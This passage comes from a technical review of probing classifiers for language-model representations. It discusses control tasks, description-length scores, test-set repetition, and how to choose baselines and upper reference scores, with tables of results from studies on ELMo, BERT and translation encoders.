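Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.1 points and almost quadruples selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random inputs and units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not improve selectivity here. Using less training data and penalising large weights both increased it on this task.

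The most selective probe is not always the right one. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that a given word depends on. In the control version, each word type always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). But after Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity, one with two hidden layers (92.8%) was still more accurate than a simpler bilinear probe (91.0%). Some information about sentence structure may be present in a form that the simpler probe cannot use.

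A control task keeps the vectors and changes the labels, so it shows how much this probe can memorise. A random network keeps the labels and changes the vectors, so it shows how much of the score depends on what the representation owes to training. Hewitt and Liang did both, which gives the following accuracies for parts of speech. (The control scores come from subtracting selectivity from accuracy.)

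| Vectors | Linear probe: real tags | Linear probe: control | Hidden layer: real tags | Hidden layer: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 97.0 | 88.2 |

Each probe predicts the real part-of-speech tags almost equally well from ELMo's second layer and from the untrained LSTM. On the control task, accuracy is 7 to 11 points lower with the second layer, because words are harder to memorise from its vectors. Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe on the untrained LSTM relies heavily on word identity, while the probe on ELMo must rely on something that emerged in training. Similarly, ELMo's first layer gives slightly higher accuracy than its second on the real tags, but that may only be because it is closer to the words.

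This explanation is plausible, but a control task cannot confirm it, because the control score shows what a probe can memorise when there is no pattern to learn. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* argues that networks tend to learn simple patterns where there are any, so a probe that memorises random tags may not need to memorise real ones. Comparing accuracy on seen and unseen words is a more direct test of whether the probe memorised, because it uses the original labels.

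Selectivity is also hard to interpret when the property is close to word identity. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models, up to the size of Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's lexeme ("walk" for both "walk" and "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). On English, linear probes identified the lexeme in the early layers with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy, but selectivity stayed near zero at every depth. For inflection, accuracy was around 0.9 or higher and selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6.

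Li and Subramani take the first result as a sign that the probes picked up surface correlations, but selectivity would be low even if the vectors encoded the lexeme perfectly. To name a word's lexeme, a probe mostly has to recognise the word and recall its lexeme, and the control task likewise requires it to recognise a word and recall its label. The inflection result is easier to interpret, since thousands of words share the label "plural" and a probe can learn what their vectors have in common.

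Control tasks work best for properties of single words. To make one for whole sentences, a researcher would have to assign an arbitrary label to each sentence, but few sentences occur twice. Belinkov considers it unclear how to extend control tasks to sentences.

### Description length

Accuracy measures only how well the probe performs after training on all its data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a score that also depends on how hard it was to reach that accuracy. The score is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit all the labels to a receiver who already has the vectors. The easier the labels are to predict from the vectors, the shorter the message can be.

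They calculate this length in two ways. The simpler one is the online code, which needs only an ordinary probe.

1. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's design, its training procedure and its random seed.
2. The sender transmits the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without compression. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both sides train the probe on these labels. They use the same data and seed, so they end up with identical probes.
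4. The sender uses the probe to compress the next block of labels, up to 0.2% of the data. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, the label costs −log₂ p bits.
5. Both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue with the next block. The blocks end at 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100% of the data.

If t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total is

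L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors).

The formula gives the length directly, so nobody has to send anything. A made-up case with 1,000 items and four labels shows how a probe that learns quickly gets a shorter length. The probabilities are those the probe gives to the correct label.

| Items | Trained network: probability | Trained network: bits | Random network: probability | Random network: bits |
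|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe yet | 200 | no probe yet | 200 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.40 | 132 |
| 201–400 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.60 | 147 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.90 | 91 |
| Total | | 307 | | 571 |

By the last block, the probe on the random network is nearly as good as the probe on the trained model, but its message is 86% longer because it needed more examples to get there. The online code thus sums up the whole learning curve in one number, so researchers don't have to choose how much to restrict the training data.

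Voita and Titov compared ELMo with Tenney and colleagues' random orthonormal version of it on seven of the edge-probing tasks. The table gives the first-layer results. Both ratios divide the random network's figure by the trained network's, and the error ratio is calculated from the rounded accuracies.

| Task | Accuracy: trained | Accuracy: random | Error ratio | Kilobits: trained | Kilobits: random | Length ratio |
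|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 2.0 | 192 | 294 | 1.5 |
| Constituents | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1.9 |
| Dependencies | 94.0 | 90.3 | 1.6 | 74 | 106 | 1.4 |
| Entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 1.3 | 27 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 1.9 | 212 | 365 | 1.7 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 1.3 | 51 | 65 | 1.3 |
| Relations | 75.2 | 69.1 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 1.3 |

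On parts of speech, the trained network is 2.1 points more accurate than the random one, while encoding the labels takes 53% more bits with the random network. The random network also makes about twice as many errors, and across the seven tasks the error ratio is usually close to the ratio of code lengths. Voita and Titov present the gap in bits as a difference that accuracy fails to show, but much of the apparent near tie arises because both scores are close to the maximum. A researcher can therefore see the difference by counting errors, without calculating a code length.

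Description length adds more when the accuracies mislead. On ELMo's embedding layer, Voita and Titov's probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's control task, so its selectivity was negative. But the real tags took only 173 kilobits to encode, compared with 302 for the control tags. At this layer, a word has the same vector in every sentence. That vector fully determines the word's control tag but not its real one, since "run" can be a noun or a verb. The probe can therefore reach higher accuracy on the control task, but the control tags take more bits because it has to learn them word by word.

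Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on the embedding layer with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real tags in eight designs and lower in two, while the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. When they compared ELMo's two upper layers on parts of speech, the random seed could change which layer had the higher accuracy, but the first layer always had the shorter code.

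Their second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and adds the bits needed to describe the labels given that probe. It also prunes unnecessary units. On the embedding layer, the probe for real tags kept 33 and 49 units in the outputs of its two hidden layers, while the probe for control tags kept 214 and 137. The variational and online codes mostly agree, with one exception among the comparisons with random networks. For coreference at the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits compared with 65).

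### Removing repeated items from the test set

A near tie may also come from the test data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 test sets for ten edge-probing tasks and found that many test items also occur in the training data. If "Google" is always labelled as an organisation in the training data, a probe can label it correctly in the test set without any information about the sentence.

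They defined an item as solvable by exact memorisation if it occurs in the training data with only one label. They removed all such items from the test sets but not from the training data, then compared BERT and RoBERTa with fully random versions of the same networks. The table shows results for BERT and a probe with one hidden layer. The paper reports the accuracies after cleaning and the percentage by which they fell, so the gaps before cleaning can be calculated.

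| Test set | Items removed | BERT's lead before (points) | BERT's lead after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97% | 14 | 35 |
| Named entities (CoNLL 2003) | 87% | 12 | 29 |
| Type of dependency (Penn Treebank) | 62% | 28 | 43 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32% | 25 | 29 |
| Relations (SemEval) | 3% | 39 | 39 |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 8 | 7 |

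After cleaning, the random networks lost more accuracy than the trained ones in 11 of the 17 sets. In four of the other six, cleaning removed too few items to matter much. In the remaining two, the task is to tell whether one word depends on another. Cleaning removed 42% and 68% of the items in these sets, but the gap did not widen, so repetition evidently does not explain why the random network comes close on that task.

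Repeated items can also interact with class frequencies. In the coreference data, 78% of the test pairs have the answer "no", and the accuracy of linear probes rose after cleaning. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the two answers, the expected pattern appeared, and the random version of BERT lost 19 points more than the trained one with the hidden-layer probe.

The 97% for parts of speech looks too high to be the share of test words that had a single tag in training. Zhang and Bowman's word lookup, which also labels words with several tags, got only 89.9% right on newspaper text. The 97% may instead be close to the share of all test words that occurred in training, in which case the cleaned set would consist mainly of new words. Either way, the cleaned set contains only about 1,600 of the original 56,684 words, and these are unlikely to be typical of English.

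The wider gap of 35 points may reflect good embeddings as much as good use of context, because a fully random BERT lacks the trained embeddings that help a probe with new words. Testing a network with trained embeddings and random layers on the cleaned data would separate the two effects, but Ray Choudhury and Kalra did not include one. Their random networks were already 14 points behind on parts of speech before cleaning, whereas Hewitt and Liang's experiment started from a near tie.

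Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that with clean test data an ordinary probe is enough and description length may be unnecessary. They also argue theoretically that a simple probe with p weights and n training items has a description length of approximately (p/2) log n, whatever the vectors contain. Any difference in total length would then come from how well the probe fits the labels, which accuracy already reflects. But the approximation holds for large n, whereas the online code starts from a thousandth of the data, and it does not hold for the two-layer probes that Voita and Titov used. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit the argument to large datasets and do not offer it as a general criticism.

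### Why simpler probes are no general cure

Hewitt and Liang's probes were more selective on parts of speech when they were smaller or trained on less data. However, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) found in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* that severe restrictions can favour the static-embedding baseline, so whatever a heavily restricted probe still finds is not necessarily clearly encoded.

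They probed BERT's embedding layer and its sixth layer, the best one for their tasks, on English web text. One task was to name the grammatical relation between two words, and the other was to decide whether one word depends on the other. They reduced the probe's training data step by step from 4,096 word pairs to 64 and, in a separate experiment, its single hidden layer from 64 units to one.

- With up to 1,024 training pairs for naming relations, and up to 512 for detecting them, the embedding layer scored higher than the sixth layer. Only with more data did the sixth layer pull ahead.
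- With very few hidden units, the two layers scored almost the same.

If the sixth layer encodes grammatical relations more clearly, its lead should grow as the probe gets weaker. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that a probe with little data learns the simplest clues first. For example, the word "the" almost always has the same relation to its noun, and it is easiest to recognise in the embedding layer, where its representation varies only with its position. An informal look at the errors supported this explanation.

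Zhang and Bowman's trained networks, by contrast, stayed well ahead of word lookup when the data shrank. The two results are compatible because the amounts of data are so different. Zhang and Bowman's smallest set was 1% of a treebank, or several hundred sentences, while 1,024 word pairs come from about 80 sentences. A single small test size could fall on either side of the point where the two scores cross, which is why Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend plotting the score over a series of restrictions.

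This problem affects the online code less. Voita and Titov's dependency task has 203,919 training items, so the first 1,024 make up only 0.5% of the labels. Even if the embeddings do better on those items, the rest of the data can easily outweigh that advantage.

Vector size can also distort the comparison. ELMo's embedding layer has 512 dimensions and its first contextual layer has 1,024. At its original size, the embedding layer scored lower than the contextual layer at every amount of training data. Kunz and Kuhlmann then joined each embedding to a copy of itself, which doubled its length without adding information. The doubled embeddings beat the contextual layer until the probe had 2,048 training examples. With all the data, they scored about 73%, no better than the originals, compared with 86% for the contextual layer. The early improvement must come from how the probe trains on longer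 vectors, so a comparison with little data needs vectors of equal length.

Kunz and Kuhlmann also raise a more basic doubt, which they call the context-only hypothesis. A probe for grammar could work by reading off the neighbouring words and learning the grammar itself from its training labels. When they ran Zhang and Bowman's neighbouring-word test on BERT, with a vocabulary of 8,282, the probe named the following word correctly 62% of the time at layer 3 and the preceding word 51% of the time at layer 2, compared with 11% to 12% at ELMo's embedding layer. They argue that none of the usual baselines rules the hypothesis out. Static embeddings and control tasks give a probe no information about the neighbours. A random network does give some, but the trained network may store the same information in a form the probe can use more easily.

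Zhang and Bowman's results count against the simplest version of this hypothesis for LSTMs, since probes identified the exact neighbouring words best from the untrained network but still predicted tags less accurately from it than from the trained one. The results do not rule out a version in which the trained network stores what kind of word the neighbour is. The dispute over that version is partly about definitions, because a vector that records "preceded by a determiner" already contains some grammar. The checks can show that a property is easier to learn from the trained network than from the baseline, and for which probes and amounts of data this holds.

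## Choosing an upper reference score and reading the gap below it

A probe can beat every baseline and still recover only part of what there is to predict. Suppose that a word lookup tags 82% of words correctly and a probe on a trained network tags 88%. The gain of six points is large if 90% is the best that anyone can do, and modest if 99% is. The distance from the baseline to the skyline, the estimate of that best possible score, is called the headroom, and

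share of headroom recovered = (probe − baseline) / (skyline − baseline).

With a skyline of 90%, the probe recovers 6 of the 8 percentage points of headroom, or 75%. With a skyline of 99%, it recovers 6 of 17, or 35%. The share depends on the skyline as much as on the probe, so it means little unless the reader knows where the skyline came from.

### Four kinds of skyline

To the three sources of skylines in Belinkov's review, one can add the probed network itself after further training.

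| Skyline | How researchers obtain it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Human agreement | Several people label the same items | People's disagreements mark the limit of what anyone can predict |
| Best published result | Look it up | The published system solved the same task on the same items |
| Dedicated model | Train a new model to predict the property from raw text | The new model is a good one and has enough labelled data |
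| Fine-tuned network | Continue training the probed network on the property | The labels suffice to adapt the whole network |

Human agreement is the natural limit for properties that people find ambiguous, but there are several ways to calculate it. Suppose annotators answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make mistakes independently. Two of them will agree on 82% of the items (0.9² + 0.1²). A classifier that is always right would match a single annotator on 90% of the items and the majority vote of three annotators on 97%. A probe that scores 88% against one annotator's labels would therefore exceed a "human bound" set at the 82% agreement rate while remaining below the 90% ceiling.

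Even with a careful estimate of the ceiling, the conclusion depends on the classifier. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) derives a ceiling from disagreements between annotators and compares five classifiers with it. The results ranged from 0.732 to 1.009 on a ratio where 1 means the classifier has reached the ceiling. A researcher who tested only the highest-scoring classifier would have concluded that there was nothing left to predict.

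A published result takes the least work, and a dedicated model gives the researcher the most control. If the data are artificial, it is even possible to calculate the ceiling exactly. *THEIA* (2026) does this for a network that computes with three truth values: true, false and unknown. One of its probes predicts whether any of four inputs is unknown. Each input is unknown with a probability of 0.15, and at some points in the network only k of the four have arrived. If one of those k is unknown, the answer is certain, and this happens with a probability of 1 − 0.85^k. Otherwise the best guess is "no", which is correct whenever all four inputs are known. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

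ceiling(k) = (1 − 0.85^k) + 0.85⁴.

With two inputs, the formula gives a maximum accuracy of 80%, so no probe could do better than one that scores 80% at that point. There is no such formula for calculating the maximum accuracy on natural language.

For the fourth kind of skyline, researchers usually add a linear layer to the pretrained network and train all the weights together, as *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) does with BERT. A fine-tuned network can score much higher than a dedicated model. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tests image models on recognising types of infrastructure in satellite data. Its supervised baseline reached a class-averaged F1 of 0.392, while the best fine-tuned model reached 0.579. Four fine-tuned models beat the supervised baseline even with 30% of the labels. Using 0.392 as the skyline would have made any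 probe on these models look far closer to the limit than it was.

### Linear probes beside published records

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained linear probes on every layer of six language models, including versions of ELMo and BERT. For ten of their 17 tasks, they could quote the best published score from a system that did not use pretrained contextual vectors.

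The table shows their results for BERT-large at the best layer for each task, with a probe on GloVe vectors as the baseline. The last column is calculated from the other three. Scores are out of 100, but the metric differs between tasks.

| Task | GloVe | BERT-large | Published record | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCG tags | 71.6 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 98% |
| Part of speech (newspapers) | 90.5 | 96.7 | 98.0 | 84% |
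| Part of speech (web text) | 83.9 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 100% |
| Short phrases | 62.3 | 93.6 | 95.8 | 94% |
| Named entities | 53.2 | 84.4 | 91.4 | 82% |
| Semantic tags | 80.9 | 93.8 | 95.2 | 91% |
| Grammatical errors | 14.9 | 46.5 | 39.8 | 127% |
| Prepositions: role | 40.8 | 79.2 | 66.9 | 147% |
| Prepositions: function | 51.5 | 90.1 | 78.3 | 144% |
| Whether an event happened | 49.7 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 97% |

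The linear probe beat the record on three tasks. The two preposition tasks involve identifying what a preposition expresses, for example that "for" in "booked for two nights" marks a duration. A share above 100% means that the record was not an upper limit on performance. BERT had learned from about 3.3 billion words of text before the probe was trained on any labels, and the record-holding systems used no such contextual vectors.

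In the web-text row, the share of headroom recovered is sensitive to the choice of skyline. Liu and colleagues give the record as 95.82 in one table and 96.73 in another. BERT-large recovers 99.8% of the headroom with the lower figure and 93% with the higher one. When a probe scores this close to its skyline, a small error in the skyline can account for the whole gap.

Averages are also a poor guide here. Over the ten tasks, linear probes on BERT-large averaged 85, and the records set by specialised systems averaged about 83. In the probes' average, large leads on prepositions offset a shortfall of seven points on named entities.

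### Larger probes where the linear ones fell short

Liu and colleagues then asked why some linear probes did badly. They used the original ELMo, whose probe had scored far below the record on named entities and grammatical errors, and added two tasks that require detailed knowledge of syntax. One was to name the phrase three levels above a word in the sentence's tree, and the other was to find the words or phrases joined by a conjunction such as "and".

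One study compared a linear probe with three stronger probes, all using frozen vectors. The first had a hidden layer of 1,024 units and still used only the target word's vector. The second passed the sentence's vectors through a small LSTM, trained on the task's labels, and then a linear layer. These two probes had almost the same number of weights, so any difference in their accuracy should come from the LSTM's access to the other words rather than from size. The third combined a larger, bidirectional LSTM with a hidden layer and served as an upper bound.

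| Probe on ELMo | Grammatical errors | Phrase three levels up |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29.4 | 67.5 |
| Hidden layer | 47.5 | 78.8 |
| Small LSTM + linear | 48.9 | 85.0 |
| Large LSTM + hidden layer | 48.3 | 90.4 |

For grammatical errors, the hidden layer raised the probe's score by 18 points, to well above the published record of 39.8. The LSTM added hardly anything more. The word's own vector evidently held most of the useful information, but in a form that a linear probe could not use.

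On syntax, by contrast, the hidden layer helped, but the small LSTM scored another six points higher with slightly fewer weights. On the conjunction task, the linear probe scored 38.7 and the large LSTM 87.1. Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo does not capture the information these tasks need, because a probe that could learn it from the context outperformed a larger probe that could not.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the LSTM used ELMo's vectors for the other words, and some of the information may already have been in those vectors. A safer conclusion is that the information was not available from the single word's vector.

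On named entity recognition, most of the gap came from the restrictions on the probe. The linear probe on ELMo scored 82.9, and the record was 91.4. Replacing the linear probe with the large LSTM raised the score to 90.1, which closed 7.2 points of the 8.5-point gap without changing ELMo.

### A tagger trained as the upper bound

In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) built their own skyline. To find out what translation systems learn about English, they trained LSTM encoders on two million sentences from United Nations documents, with Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian or Chinese as the target language. Their probe had one hidden layer of 500 units.

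They probed for parts of speech and for 66 semantic tags, which make finer distinctions. For example, "herself" is reflexive in "Sarah bought herself a book" and emphatic in "Sarah herself bought a book", though its part of speech is the same in both.

For the skyline, they trained a network of the same general design as their translation systems to turn sentences directly into sequences of tags. Its accuracy estimates how well such a network can tag when trained only for that task. The baseline was word lookup. The probe scores are averages over the five target languages, at the best layer.

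| | Part of speech | Semantic tags |
|---|---|---|
| Word lookup | 91.95 | 82.00 |
| Probe, left-to-right encoder | 92.0 | 88.2 |
| Probe, bidirectional encoder | 93.3 | 91.9 |
| Dedicated tagger | 95.55 | 91.41 |

A probe's gap to the skyline should be reported with the baseline, because similar gaps can correspond to very different gains over the baseline. The left-to-right encoder is 3.6 points below the dedicated tagger on parts of speech and 3.2 points below it on semantic tags. On parts of speech, the probe recovers only about 1% of the headroom between the baseline and the skyline, because word lookup does about as well, while on semantic tags it recovers 66%.

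On semantic tags, the bidirectional encoder scores higher than the dedicated tagger that serves as the "upper bound". A likely reason is that the tagger learned only from about 42,500 tagged sentences, while the encoder had also learned from the two million translated ones. On parts of speech, the tagger scores 2.4 points below the record that Liu and colleagues quote for the same collection of newspaper text. A dedicated model shows what one design can do with one set of labels, so it is worth training more than one before calling the result a ceiling.

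### Comparisons that are unfair to one side

The skyline must be a score on the same task. Tenney and colleagues warn that their edge-probing scores are generally not comparable with those of full systems, because the probe is given the correct spans and only has to label them, while a full system must also find them. Suppose a parser finds 90% of the phrases in a text and labels 95% of those correctly, and so gets 85.5% of all phrases right. A probe that is given every phrase and labels 87% correctly appears to beat the parser, although it is eight points worse at labelling.

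Researchers also can't compare a probe's accuracy with a parser's published accuracy if they have simplified the test items. In one of their tasks, Liu and colleagues gave the probe pairs of words and asked whether one depends on the other. Half the pairs were correct and half contained a random wrong word. A parser has to pick the right word out of the whole sentence, which is harder. A probe that rejects each wrong word with a probability of 95% would reject all of them only 38% of the time if there were 19, assuming independent errors.

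The comparison can sometimes be repaired. The published scores for prepositions covered expressions of several words, such as "in front of", while Liu and colleagues probed only single words. They therefore recalculated the earlier system's score on single-word prepositions and used the result as the upper reference score. Recalculating a score this way requires the system's predictions, which are not always available.

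Metrics and labeling methods can differ even when the task looks the same. Tenney and colleagues treat every possible label as a separate yes-or-no decision and report F1, even for parts of speech, where published taggers are scored on accuracy. Published systems for named entities often choose the labels of a whole sentence together, which rules out impossible sequences, while a probe that labels each word separately can still produce them.

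Skyline probes like those in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* are trained on examples from the same dataset as the test items. A probe trained on other data can score lower for that reason alone, even if the vectors contain all the information it needs.

Published records also go out of date. When Liu and colleagues quoted 91.4 for named entities, a system built on ELMo by Matthew Peters and colleagues had already set a new record on the same dataset, but their rule against pretrained vectors excluded it. The rule made sense for their question, which was how frozen vectors compare with systems that lack them. For a claim about how well any system can do, the ELMo system would have been the better reference. Anyone quoting a record should give its date and conditions, and check for newer results on the same version of the test set.

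### Finding the cause of a gap

Once the comparison is fair, the remaining gap can come from the probe, the vectors or the labels. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one part of the experiment at a time. They should make the same changes to the baseline, because a larger probe or more data will usually raise its score too.

1. Train a larger probe on the same vectors, for example one with a hidden layer. If the linear probe cannot even fit its training data, it is too weak for the task. If it fits them perfectly and fails on new items, extra capacity is less likely to help.
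2. Vary the amount of labelled data and plot the scores. If the curve is still rising at the end, more labels would narrow the gap. The skyline needs the same labels: in *Infra-Bench CLS*, cutting them to 30% lowered the best fine-tuned model's F1 by 9% and the linear probes' by 5% to 18%.
3. Probe every layer separately, and then a learned mixture of all the layers.
4. Let the probe use the vectors of the surrounding words, as Liu and colleagues did with an LSTM.
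5. Fine-tune the whole network on the same labels.
6. Read a sample of the remaining errors and check the labels by hand.

| Result | Most likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|
| A hidden layer closes it, with the same vectors and labels | Weak probe |
| It keeps shrinking as the probe gets more labels | Information that is hard to extract |
| Another layer or a mixture closes it | Information missing from the probed layer, or hard to extract there |
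| Only the surrounding vectors close it | Information missing from the word's own vector |
| Only fine-tuning closes it | Information missing from the frozen vectors, or too hard for every probe tried |
| All models stop at a similar score, and the remaining labels are doubtful | Label noise |

No sharp line separates a weak probe from information that is hard to extract. Each probe gives only a lower bound on the information in the vectors. *InfoTaxa* (2026) estimated how much an image model's vectors reveal about an organism's taxonomic family, where knowing the family exactly would be worth 6.13 bits. The estimate was 5.73 bits using a probe with a hidden layer and 5.58 using one that looks up the most similar training images. The lookup probe fell further behind for species, which have many more classes. The higher estimate is the better one, but an untested probe might extract more.

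For the same reason, a failed probe cannot prove that information is missing. *THEIA* acknowledges that although the failure of its larger standard probes makes it unlikely that the information is just beyond a linear probe's reach, a much more powerful network designed for the task might still find it. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about vectors that differ for every sentence supports the same caution.

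Belinkov and colleagues give a good example of a network that retained information a probe could not easily extract. Besides the translation systems, they trained a network to reproduce its English input. Its output scored 96.6 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the original text, so its vectors together must have preserved nearly all the words. Yet a probe that read single vectors from the top layer scored only 82.1% on semantic tags, about the same as word lookup.

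Label noise is easy to miss because it looks like an error by the probe. Belinkov and colleagues printed the first three cases in which the word "and" was apparently mislabelled using their top layer but labelled correctly using the first. They found that the official label was wrong in two cases, and they thought the top-layer prediction was defensible in the third. Three examples chosen this way can't be used to estimate the dataset's error rate, but they show why it helps to read the errors.

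Other labels are debatable rather than wrong. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) discuss the phrase "our new mobile number". The annotators gave "our" a general label for a whole and its parts, but BERT's vector for the word lay among the examples of possession. The guidelines reserve possession for things that have monetary value and can change hands, so the disagreement depends on whether a phone number meets that definition, which has little to do with BERT.

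The gap can also be partly due to chance. Zhou and Srikumar found that training the same classifier repeatedly on a preposition task could change its accuracy by as much as 8%. On such a task, a gap of a few points should be confirmed over several runs before it is interpreted.

### How much of a gap comes from the choice of layer

Tenney and colleagues probed BERT in two ways. In one, they joined each word's embedding to its vector from the top layer. In the other, they used a weighted sum of all the layers, embeddings included, and let the probe learn the weights for each task. These are the F1 scores for naming the type of a phrase:

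| | Embeddings only | Embeddings + top layer | Mixture of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.4 | 83.7 | 86.7 |
| BERT-large | 69.0 | 80.1 | 87.0 |

A researcher who used only the top layer of BERT-large would get a score 19.9 points short of perfect and might conclude that the network encodes rather little about phrases. The mixture reduces the shortfall to 13.0 points, so the change in layers accounts for 6.9 of the 19.9 points, or 35%. Any realistic skyline would be below 100, which would make the proportion larger.

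Vector size cannot explain the mixture's improvement over the joined vectors, since the mixture has 1,024 dimensions and the joined vectors have 2,048. Tenney and colleagues attribute the improvement to the middle layers, which hold the most relevant information, while the top layers may specialise in predicting words.

The choice of layer also reverses the ranking of the two networks. BERT-base leads BERT-large by 3.6 points with the top layer but is slightly behind with the mixture. BERT-large has 24 layers and BERT-base has 12, so their top layers are not equivalent.

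Liu and colleagues' results for CCG tags show the same effect against an actual skyline, the record of 94.7. A linear probe on BERT-large scored 87.65 at the top layer, seven points below the record, and 94.28 at layer 16, so the choice of layer accounts for 94% of the gap. Picking the best of 24 layers can inflate a score, but probably not by much here, because the neighbouring layers scored 94.21 and 94.13. A learned mixture of the layers, which avoids picking one, scored 94.48.

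A single layer sometimes scores higher than a mixture of layers. On parts of speech, Tenney and colleagues' BERT-base scored 97.0 with the top layer and 96.7 with the mixture. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the first LSTM layer of the recurrent ELMo models outperformed a mixture on most tasks. Trying both is worthwhile before attributing a gap to the network.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning comes last because it changes the vectors. If a fine-tuned network reaches the skyline, the architecture can compute the property, but the frozen vectors may not have contained it.

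Zhou and Srikumar probed the last layer of BERT-base before and after fine-tuning it on each of five tasks. They tried many classifiers, from linear ones to two-layer networks, trained each ten times and reported the best average accuracy.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions: role | 77.51 | 81.62 | 4.11 |
| Prepositions: function | 86.13 | 88.40 | 2.27 |
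| Part of speech | 93.59 | 95.95 | 2.36 |
| Relations between nouns | 86.85 | 90.03 | 3.18 |
| Grammatical relations | 91.52 | 94.82 | 3.30 |

Even before fine-tuning, a linear classifier could separate the training examples of every task without error. The shortfall therefore came from errors on new examples, which a more flexible probe would not obviously fix. Fine-tuning moved the classes apart. For relations between nouns, it increased the smallest distance between two classes from 0.42 to 4.73, which should make it easier to find a boundary that also works for new examples.

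Some of these gains might have been available without fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' linear probe on the same version of BERT scored 84.65 on preposition function at the last layer and 87.94 at layer 8. That 3.3-point difference is larger than the 2.3 points Zhou and Srikumar gained by fine-tuning. On preposition role, the best layer added only 1.5 points over the last, while fine-tuning added 4.1. These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different probes and versions of the data, but a fine-tuned skyline should be compared with the best frozen layer, not just the last one.

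The network also has to be fine-tuned on the property in question. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) applied edge probing to versions of BERT fine-tuned on other tasks, such as question answering. Most probe scores fell by 0.5% to 2%. Fine-tuning on dependency parsing raised the score for phrase types by 4%, presumably because both tasks depend on syntax, but lowered the scores for coreference and other tasks closer to meaning. Scores varied by about 0.7 in either direction across repeated fine-tuning runs, so the smallest of these changes may be due to chance.

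## A worked example: ten sentence tasks with lower and upper references

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested two dozen sentence encoders on ten probing tasks. They also reported several baselines and an estimated upper bound for each task, so we can calculate how much of the gap between a baseline and the upper bound an encoder closes, and see how much the result depends on the baseline.

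This early study covers recurrent and convolutional networks, and Conneau and colleagues listed transformers as future work when they presented it, so its scores are here only to show the method. The tasks are still in use. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) trains linear probes on them at every layer of language models. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) omits two of the tasks because half of their sentences are deliberately not fluent, which can disrupt the parsing its method relies on.

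### The ten tasks

The sentences come from books and are 5 to 28 words long. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

| Task | What the probe predicts from the sentence vector | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | The range that the number of words falls into | 6 |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 fairly common words the sentence contains | 1,000 |
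| Swapped words | Whether two neighbours have changed places ("This new was information") | 2 |
| Tree depth | The number of levels in the sentence's parse tree | 8 |
| Top constituents | The sequence of main phrases, such as noun phrase and verb phrase | 20 |
| Tense | Whether the main verb is past or present | 2 |
| Subject number | Whether the main subject is singular or plural | 2 |
| Object number | The same for the direct object | 2 |
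| Odd word | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original one | 2 |
| Swapped clauses | Whether two coordinate clauses have changed places | 2 |

An automatic parser supplied the labels for tree depth, top constituents, tense and the two number tasks.

Conneau and colleagues tried to keep probes from succeeding through obvious shortcuts. In the tense and number tasks, the word forms that decide the answer never occur in both the training and the test data, so a probe cannot memorise their labels. For tree depth, they sampled sentences so that length would not reveal depth. Their length baseline confirms that this worked, since a classifier given only sentence length scores 18.1% on tree depth, barely above the 17.9% from always choosing the most common depth.

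### The encoders and their baselines

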